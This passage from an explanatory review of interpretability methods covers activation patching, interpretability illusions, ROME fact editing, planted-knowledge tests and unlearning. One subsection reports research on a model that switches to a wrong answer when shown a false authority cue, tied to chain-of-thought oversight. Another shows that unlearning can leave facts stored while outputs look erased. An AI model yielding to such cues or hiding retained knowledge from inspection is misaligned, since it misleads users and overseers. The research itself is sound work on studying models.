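|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole activation that contains it had almost none. Most of the effect also vanished when the patch left out the part of the direction that can't influence the output. In the residual stream, where the part left out was the part the name mover heads can't read, all three patches gave similar results. Everything the model adds at that position goes into the residual stream, so no earlier component can send information around the patch.

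Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. By the standard of the randomization tests described earlier, a successful patch of this kind is not evidence of anything the block has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They point out that the check can also reject the correct direction. In the three-unit network, removing the part of h₃'s direction that doesn't affect y and patching along the rest raises y from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

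This is a good objection to using the check on the three-unit network, but it depends on scaling. The calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. The illusory direction gives 2.6 when treated the same way, which is better than the correct direction does. If we rescale both remainders to length 1, both give 5. In either case, the check can't tell which direction is correct, because y depends on only one combination of the units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in this network, since a change of coordinates can make the illusory direction take the role of h₃. They argue that the labels mean more in a real model, where such a change would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

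The two teams also disagree about whether the MLP direction had a meaningful effect. Patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues got similar numbers when they repeated the experiment, and they consider 4% a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would roughly halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the model's preference, even if patching it alone can't change the answer.

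Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction in an MLP block could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, while patching the block's whole activation had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This weakens the experiment as evidence about how models represent facts, but it also supports the practical warning, because a researcher could run the same search on a single fact and mistake the result for the fact's location.

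Patching a block's whole activation is therefore a useful check on claims about location. If it has no effect, the block's normal output probably isn't carrying the information on those prompts, even if patching one direction inside the block changes the model's output. The exception would be a block with two parts that both carry the information and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect nearly every MLP block between two communicating components to contain directions that change the model's output when patched.

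Testing on new prompts helps catch directions that fit only a few examples, but it doesn't rule out inactive pathways, since the direction in the name task worked on new names and sentences. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related problem with searches that rotate a whole activation space. A neuron with no causal role can become part of a supposed feature if the search combines it with a direction that does affect the output, such as one for grammatical number.

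### More than one circuit, and more than one algorithm

Activation patching may trace one real pathway when there are others. In the small network, any group of units that includes a or b reproduces y perfectly with the other units set to zero. Six of the seven possible groups meet this condition, and each of the six is a circuit, meaning a part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself.

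In the three-neuron-wide XOR network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to match the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching.

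The problem may be less severe in models trained on more tasks. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, but they are also far larger, and larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't reliably leave a single candidate in their experiments.

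Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for steering a model's behaviour but less helpful for removing a capability, because disabling one circuit may leave another intact, just as disabling a leaves b.

Researchers usually test whether a network implements an algorithm by swapping activations between runs and counting how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. A perfect score would suggest that the network does implement the algorithm, a relation called causal abstraction. The test requires a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one such map can exist for the same network and algorithm.

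Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network can match any algorithm for the task it solves. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Roughly, the first condition lets the map recover the whole input from any layer and relabel it with the variables the algorithm needs. The second lets the map translate each swap into an activation that produces the required answer. The map can then perform all the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

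The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map can score well even when the network can't. With such a map, they got perfect scores on the name task from Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

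Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. With linear maps, scores rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, so this restriction does seem to make the test informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have some.

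Still, linearity is an assumption about how networks represent information, and it can determine where a variable appears to be. On a task that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps found the expected variables in the early layers of a small network but did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps found them about equally well in every layer. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. This problem affects searches for features more than causal tracing, which copies a layer's whole output and so doesn't require a learned map.

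### An influence with no compact site

Patching can also fail to find any site for a behaviour that is easy to observe. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model responds to a false appeal to authority. The model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor endorsed a particular wrong option. It chose that option 112 times with the statement, and in 48 of those cases it answered correctly without the statement.

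Li and colleagues then ran seven patching tests, copying activations from the run without the cue into the run with it. If m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the suggested one, they measured

restoration = (m_patched − m_cue) / (m_no cue − m_cue),

with results limited to between 0 and 1. If m was 2 without the cue and −1 with it, a patch that brought it to 0.5 would score 1.5/3 = 0.5. They compared the cases in which the cue had changed the answer with control cases in which it hadn't. A site that carried the cue's influence should show more restoration in the first group.

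Only one of the seven tests found such a difference. It scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions for the sites that best separated 33 changed cases from 33 controls. Choosing the best sites after looking at the results tends to produce a difference even by chance, and two further checks did not confirm this one. Patching the selected sites together produced more restoration in the controls, as did testing selected sites on cases left out of the selection.

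These results are good evidence against the particular sites the scan selected, but much weaker evidence that no compact site exists. The denominator of the restoration score varied between cases and could change sign, and the score's limits at 0 and 1 distorted the averages. Li and colleagues therefore don't interpret the negative differences as evidence that the mechanism is weaker in the changed cases. They consider both a distributed mechanism and inadequate methods possible.

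Li and colleagues copied activations from the clean run into the run with the cue. This removed the cue's influence from a site, so it tested whether the site was necessary for that influence. If the cue acted through two redundant routes, patching one site at a time would find neither. Patching the selected sites together helps only if the scan had already detected both routes. Copying activations the other way, from the run with the cue into the run without it, would test whether any site is sufficient to change the answer, but none of the seven tests did this.

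### From carrying a fact to storing it

Even a perfect patching result leaves a step between "these activations carry the fact" and "these weights store it". Consider a model that answers questions about landmarks in three stages:

u = the identity of the landmark

m = the city listed for u in a table W

o = a copy of m at the end of the prompt

If we corrupt the subject and then restore u, m or o, the model recovers "Seattle", and the indirect effect is the same at all three sites. But only W stores the fact. Stage u carries the identity of the Space Needle, which later weights turn into a city, while o carries a city that earlier weights have already supplied. In causal tracing, restoring the clean embeddings of every subject token would undo the noise and recover the answer completely, but this would not show that the embeddings contain "Seattle".

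Blocking part of the route narrows the possibilities. If we restore u but hold m at its corrupted value, "Seattle" doesn't come back, so the information must pass through m. Meng and colleagues' experiment with fixed MLP outputs supports a similar conclusion about GPT-2 XL. But we would get the same result if the second stage only passed on the landmark's identity and the third stage contained the table.

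Patching alone can't show where a concept is stored, because it changes only the activations and the weights are the same in all three runs. Inferring that a site stores the answer also depends on the premise that its input identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, and that its output contains the answer because of what training put into the site's weights.

Researchers could test parts of this premise by using probes to check whether the city is readable before the site or only after it. They could also copy the site's output into a prompt that asks when the Colosseum was built. If the model gave the Space Needle's date, the output would still carry the landmark's identity, or at least more than its city. Neither test would show that the site's weights added the city, since that depends on what the model would have done with different weights.

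For this reason, Meng and colleagues treat storage as a separate hypothesis. They propose that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well. To test the hypothesis, they changed the model's weights instead of patching activations.

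## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

If a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing that layer's weights in the right way should change the model's output about its location. Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts by editing those layers with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The edits worked well, and they took this as evidence for the hypothesis. Later experiments showed that edits can work just as well in parts of the model where nobody had reason to think the fact was stored.

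### How ROME changes a fact

An MLP block multiplies its neuron activations by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a table of keys and values. A key k is the full list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, such as "Needle" in "Space Needle". Its value is v = Wk, the vector that the block adds to the stream at that token. This differs from the earlier view, in which each neuron has its own key and value.

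To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes a key k* for the subject by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs v* at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
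3. It changes W so that k* produces v*.

The third step has an exact formula:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C is a matrix that records which activations tend to occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any key k, the block's output changes by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

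When k is k*, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes exactly v*. The outputs for other subjects change less if their keys are different enough. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (0.1, 1), the output for that landmark changes by a tenth as much. This edit disturbs the other entries less than any other change to W that maps k* to v*, as measured by squared error.

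Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for 100% of original prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. Editing through knowledge neurons only raised the model's preference for the new answer from 22.2% of cases to 28.7%. In one example, ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

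### Choosing the layer

ROME can edit any MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose one using their causal tracing results, which had pointed on average to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, in the region tracing had highlighted.

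This agreement is between averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that tracing can find the right layer for a particular fact. It is also hard to reconcile with their own conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that layer 18 can hold the new fact, but the old one could have been in layer 14. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* notes that the two methods also don't match, because the tracing restored ten layers together while ROME edits only one.

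Later methods have kept ROME's basic approach. Its successor MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers and, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), can edit up to 10,000 facts. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, instead applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the rank-one pattern that ROME leaves in the weights. This pattern doesn't show which layer supplied the original answer.

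### Comparing edits with tracing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact helps to predict where one can edit it. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers, including layer 6, the default for this model. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

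where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80. They compared this with the share of the true answer's lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, using whichever token gave the largest effect.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to change by editing that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have been easier to change there if tracing identifies the best place to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

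Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score, and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that each regression explains. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, tracing alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948. Once we know which layer ROME edits, the tracing result therefore adds almost nothing to the prediction.

One explanation could be that inserting a false fact is too different from what tracing does. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more editing problems, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning on one layer or five. The fine-tuning limited how far any weight could move. The last column gives the most that tracing added to R² with any of the four editors:

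| Problem | Goal of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model give a false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it give the true answer even when the subject is noised | 0.032 |

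Fact Forcing is the closest to causal tracing because it has the same noisy input and the same goal, but tracing still added only about 3 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the traces and edit an early-to-middle layer for every fact. The Fact Erasure result matters more for safety, since a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge might well start by tracing it.

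### Does ROME succeed too often for a fair test?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. With so few failures, the scores may vary too little for tracing to predict the differences.

This objection weakens the comparison between 0.947 and 0.948. The typical error of the layer-only prediction was 0.073, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Nine layers would produce roughly that figure if eight scored close to 1 and the last scored close to 0. So the R² of 0.947 mostly reflects the difference between the last layer, where ROME fails, and the others, where it nearly always works. The correlation at layer 6 has a similar problem, because nearly all the facts have very high scores there.

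But other results from Hase and colleagues leave much more room for tracing to help. These are all for inserting a false fact:

| Editor and measure | R², layer alone | R², layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, original wording | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| ROME, rewordings | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| ROME, similar subjects left unchanged | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| MEMIT, original wording | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, original wording | 0.756 | 0.758 |

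For rewordings, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variation in edit success unexplained, and tracing explains only about 3% of that. A gain in R² also doesn't mean that larger tracing effects go with better edits. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three measures into an overall score, they found that at most layers ROME did somewhat worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer.

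A ceiling on ROME's scores therefore can't explain the whole result. Some facts may be hard to edit at any layer, and the regressions don't adjust for this, so they could miss a weak relationship. But the regressions make it unlikely that any relationship is strong enough to help someone choose a layer.

Alternatively, facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. Adding tracing raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with zero ablation in place of tracing. All of these experiments used short factual prompts in English and models with at most six billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

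### Overriding a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 3 to the logit for "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the logit for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even if the later layers still add their 3. ROME is well suited to finding such an edit because it searches for v* with all the other layers in place and continues until the new answer becomes likely.

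They present this as a hypothesis, and find it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Both teams cite the same earlier study of layer order in BERT, Meng and colleagues for its finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, and Hase and colleagues for the damage that arbitrary swaps cause. Both could be right if only nearby layers are interchangeable.

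The earlier edit to unit c in the small network is a simple case of overriding. The output is y = min(1, (w_a + w_b + w_c) · x), with incoming weights of 1, 1 and 0, so an edit only has to make the three weights add up to 0. It doesn't matter which of them it changes:

| Edit to the incoming weights | Size of the change | y at x = 1 | Units from which x is still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| c from 0 to −2 | 2.00 | 0 | a, b and c |
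| a from 1 to −1 | 2.00 | 0 | a and b |
| a and b from 1 to 0 | 1.41 | 0 | none |
| All three lowered by 2/3 | 1.15 | 0 | a, b and c |

The size of an edit here is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If an edit can change only one weight and its size can be at most 2, c is exactly as good an edit site as a, although c stored nothing. The edit at c also makes x readable there, which it wasn't before. Only the third edit removes x from the network.

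The smallest successful edit here changes all three weights and leaves x readable everywhere. Choosing the edit that does the least damage to the rest of a model therefore doesn't necessarily locate the weights that supplied the fact.

Activation patching correctly identifies a and b as the carriers here, but this doesn't predict where an edit will work, because an edit works equally well at all three units. The GPT-J results could have the same explanation, in which case they don't show that tracing is wrong about where activations carry facts. Hase and colleagues interpret them this way, as evidence that where a fact is carried and where it can be edited are different questions.

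Makelov and colleagues argue that in a transformer, a rank-one edit can work through an inactive pathway, just as a patch along a single direction can. They tested this in GPT-2 XL by approximating each ROME edit with a change along one direction of the MLP activations. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation closely matched the original edit. When they removed the part of the direction that W normally discards, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The edit seems to rely on information that is present in the layer but doesn't normally affect its output. This makes it plausible that ROME can succeed in a layer where the fact was never stored. But edits generalized best at layer 18, just below the layers where the match was close, and the comparison didn't include rewordings or related facts.

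### Why depth still matters

The closest thing to a reply from the ROME team is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), as David Bau worked on both papers. The three researchers applied ROME to a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with no attention or MLP blocks. They accept the finding that the places tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit. Like Hase's team, they found that ROME worked across a wide range of early and middle layers.

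However, Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that an edit's location affects its success, especially on rewordings. They edited three matrices in each of Mamba's layers. For two of the matrices, success on rewordings fell after about layer 43. For the third, edits in early layers carried over poorly to rewordings. This pattern was consistent with an experiment in which they restored an activation but blocked part of the route after it.

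These results are compatible with those from GPT-J, where the choice of layer also mattered a great deal but the trace of the individual fact added almost nothing. The drop after layer 43 can also be explained without reference to storage. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the subject's last token, the effect was strong up to layer 46 and negligible afterwards, presumably because the model had by then copied the relevant information to later tokens. ROME acts through the subject's last token, so an edit in a later layer comes too late wherever the fact is stored. The way edit success varies with depth therefore reflects the route that information takes, much as activation patching results do.

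### Editing truthfulness from random attention heads

Comparing edits at a chosen site with edits at random sites is a stronger test than checking only whether an edit at the chosen site works. But Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this comparison can also mislead.

They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They followed an earlier method, inference-time intervention, by training a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and selecting the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The edit added a fixed vector to each selected head's output, pointing from its average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones.

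Wang and Veitch scored the edited model's answers by multiplying a rating for truthfulness by one for informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. They repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the probed heads gave much better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This would usually count as strong evidence that the probed heads were special.

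But the method derived the edit from the same activations as the probes. A head with an inaccurate probe would also tend to give a noisy direction, so the random heads may have received worse edits. To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch trained the edit separately for each set of heads. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a threshold. In each layer, the edit had the form

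r_new = r + (a · o)Wb,

where r is the residual stream after the layer, o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, and W is the matrix that writes this output to the stream. The vectors a and b are trained, and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set.

With these optimized edits, editing the 16 probed heads worked about as well as applying the same kind of update to every head in the model, the standard for full fine-tuning. The random sets often worked just as well, including some that had failed with the simpler edit. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched full fine-tuning, though none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

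The first comparison used the right number of random heads, but the edits weren't equally good, so it wasn't a properly matched control. Its tiny p-value indicated that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but couldn't show whether it came from the heads or from the quality of the edits.

In the single-head experiment, 19 of the 24 heads did less well, so heads are not all interchangeable. If the same proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would be good enough, though 24 is a small sample. Only b in the formula is restricted to the chosen head, while a can read from all 32 heads in the layer to set the strength of the edit. The experiment therefore shows that writing through one random head can be enough to steer the model, but not that the head by itself contains enough information about truthfulness. This limitation is minor for a claim about edit sites but would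 matter for a claim about carriers.

The one advantage of editing the probed heads was slightly better results on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it generates, but caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization either. Their experiments cover only one model and one broad behaviour. Edits in many different parts of a model may change truthfulness more easily than they change a single fact, though the GPT-J results suggest that individual facts behave similarly.

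### Edits that carry over to rewordings and implications

The best remaining argument for treating edits as evidence is that an edit seems more likely to have reached the model's own representation of a fact if it also changes the model's answers to other wordings and its related beliefs, without disturbing unrelated facts. If the edit only forced one answer to one prompt, we would expect it to fail on other wordings and leave related beliefs unchanged.

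Success on rewordings is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because ROME's design makes that success likely. The key k* responds to the subject's name after many different prefixes, and CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's exact wording. A prompt that mentions "Space Needle" will therefore usually trigger the edit, whatever the rest of the sentence says. In the small network, the edit to c also works on every input, since there is only one way to present x.

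Implications are a harder test of an edit. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. Makelov and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which editing a fact often failed to change other facts that logically depended on it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

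Some of these failures may depend on which layer is edited. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues studied questions that require a model to combine facts. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain, and someone asks for the capital of the country where Picasso was born. The model has to work out that the country is Spain before it can look up the capital. They found that models tend to retrieve a fact from deeper MLP layers when the question doesn't name the fact's subject than when it does. An edit to a shallower layer can therefore change the answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" without changing the answer to the question about Picasso.

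A failure of this kind shows that the edit left another source of the old answer or another route to it. Success on implications is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the model identifies a landmark, looks up its city in a table W, and copies the city to the end of the prompt. An edit to the first stage could make the model mistake the Space Needle for the Eiffel Tower. The city, country and currency would then all change together, even though W was untouched. Testing other facts would expose this edit, because the model's answers about the Space Needle's height and date would change too.

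A better-designed edit could pass that test too, by adding a second table that responds only to the Space Needle and outweighs the old city before any later computation uses it. The model would then give consistent answers about Paris and France, and other facts about the tower would stay the same, but "Seattle" would still be in W. An edit that passes all these tests is therefore good evidence that the site comes before everything that uses the fact, but not that the site supplied the fact before the edit.

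Restricting the kind of edit would make success more informative. If an edit can only move weights towards zero, it can't override a fact by adding a stronger signal. In the small network, changing c would then do nothing, and the only way to stop y from responding to x would be to set the weights of both a and b to zero. But in a transformer, shrinking weights can also disable components that only pass the fact along, which is the same ambiguity that affects ablation. This is easier to check in a model where researchers planted the fact in known weights.

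## Models whose storage site is known because it was planted

Claims about where an ordinary language model stores a fact usually can't be checked against a known answer. Some researchers create a known answer by teaching a model something new while letting training change only certain weights. Anything the model newly knows must then come from the changes to those weights.

### Why the answer has to be independent

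Suppose a new localization method picks out 40 neurons for a fact, and an established method picks out mostly the same 40. Both methods could still be making the same mistake. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test circular in *LACUNA*, because it measures only whether the methods agree, not whether either is right. Ablations and edits don't solve the problem, since both can succeed at sites that only pass a fact along or override it.

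Planting avoids the circle because the researcher chooses the site before training the model on the fact. In the small network, where y = min(1, a + b + c), suppose all three incoming weights start at 0 and we train only a's until y matches x, which gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. We know without an interpretability method that a's weight stores x, because no other weight changed. Storage is hard to test in ordinary models partly because we don't know what the weights would have been without the concept. When we plant a concept, we do know, because we can save a copy of the weights beforehand.

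### Looking for planted text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built the first systematic test of this kind in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models whose training data ended earlier. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model and trained only a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in its MLP blocks until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly. A good localization method should then pick out the neurons those vectors belong to.

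They compared five methods. One scores neurons by their activations, one uses the integrated-gradients score from the work on knowledge neurons, and one ablates neurons one at a time. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both train a mask over all the neurons at once to find a small set that is enough to reproduce the sentence.

All five methods did far better than random guessing. When the planted site was 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, while guessing would find 0.5% of them. This is good evidence that a method can find a storage site, at least when training has just stored one sentence in a few vectors and changed nothing else.

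Chang and colleagues also tried the methods on text that the models had memorized during ordinary training, including poems, web addresses and Bible verses. Here they had no planted answer, so they ablated the neurons each method chose and measured how many tokens of the text the model still got right. These are the results for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with 0.5% of its neurons ablated:

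| Method | Change in accuracy on the target text | Change on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Ablating the neurons picked by the methods that were best at finding planted neurons reduced the model's recall of the target text the most, but it also reduced recall of other texts more. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the neurons picked for one mailing address reduced recall of parts of other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

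Two other results suggest that memorized text is spread out. The effects of ablating neurons one at a time poorly predicted the effect of ablating many together, as one would expect with redundant components. In GPT-2 XL, removing a few neurons from each of 47 layers erased much more of the target text than removing the same total number from one layer. The exception was layer 1, where the ablation also badly damaged the other texts.

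### Unlearning at the planted site or somewhere else

Finding a planted site is useful for safety only if it helps someone remove what is there. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Many first try to locate the knowledge, then change only the weights there. The experiment supplied the correct location, so the methods did not have to find it.

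The facts came from TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and the models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train the model on 90% of the questions, with all its weights free to change. The result is a model that has never seen the other 10%, which is what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. Choose a random 10% of the MLP value vectors and train only those on the remaining questions. This is the planted site.
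3. Unlearn those questions by changing either the planted vectors or an equally large random set that doesn't overlap with them.

The third step is a matched random control. Lee and colleagues repeated it with four unlearning objectives and five random seeds. One objective lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and two use preference training to steer the model away from them. The fourth, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction.

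Unlearning harder usually costs more of the knowledge one wants to keep, so they scored the whole trade-off. For an answer of n tokens, extraction strength is

ES = 1 − k/n,

where k is how much of the answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. They blended the unlearned model with the original in different proportions, plotted forgetting (1 − ES on the unwanted answers) against retention (ES on the others), and took the area under the curve. A second score measured how closely the model resembled one that had never seen the unwanted facts, at the point where its general usefulness had fallen by 5%.

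Knowing the site made no detectable difference. Two models, four objectives and two scores gave 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. The planted site had the better average in nine comparisons and the random site in seven. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the average gap in area was only 0.004 to 0.018, while the area ranged from about 0.44 to 0.64 depending on the objective and model. A repeat on synthetic personal records, with one objective and three seeds, also found no significant difference (p = 0.44).

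In the random version, the planted vectors were frozen, so they kept the values set by training on the fictional authors. The model still forgot the authors as well as it did when those vectors changed. This is the clearest case so far of an edit site that is not the storage site, because we know where the facts were stored.

Most of these objectives use only the model's final output, so they could miss information about where the facts are stored. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the facts. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the planted ones. Someone who inspected both the MLP outputs and the answers might therefore still miss that the planted vectors were intact.

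In a separate experiment, they gave a model all the facts in the ordinary way and let three published localization methods choose which 10% of the value vectors to change. Random vectors did better than all three methods on both scores, in both models. In OLMo 2, for example, the area was 0.582 for random vectors and between 0.508 and 0.542 for the three methods. Two of the methods were designed for other kinds of component, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. In follow-up tests, one of these two, WAGLE, slightly beat random selection on area twice but did worse on the second score every time, even when it chose individual weights, as its inventors intended. Because no site was planted, this experiment can't show whether the methods looked in the wrong place. The vectors that the methods score highly may also matter for many other things, in which case changing them would do more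 harm.

### Which weights unlearning methods change

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA, a set of models for testing whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the knowledge. They used an existing collection of synthetic people with email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. They split 1,200 of these people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights in a 1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all of them.

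After applying an unlearning method, they gave every weight a score for how much it had changed, or how far it had moved back towards its value before planting. Localization precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' site scores higher than a random weight from outside it. Perfect targeting gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. They compared three existing methods with one they called OracleGrad, which knows the planted site and may change nothing else. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

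| Method | Tokens of the unwanted addresses still correct | Localization precision | Leakage after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | High |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | High |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | Lower |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | Lowest |

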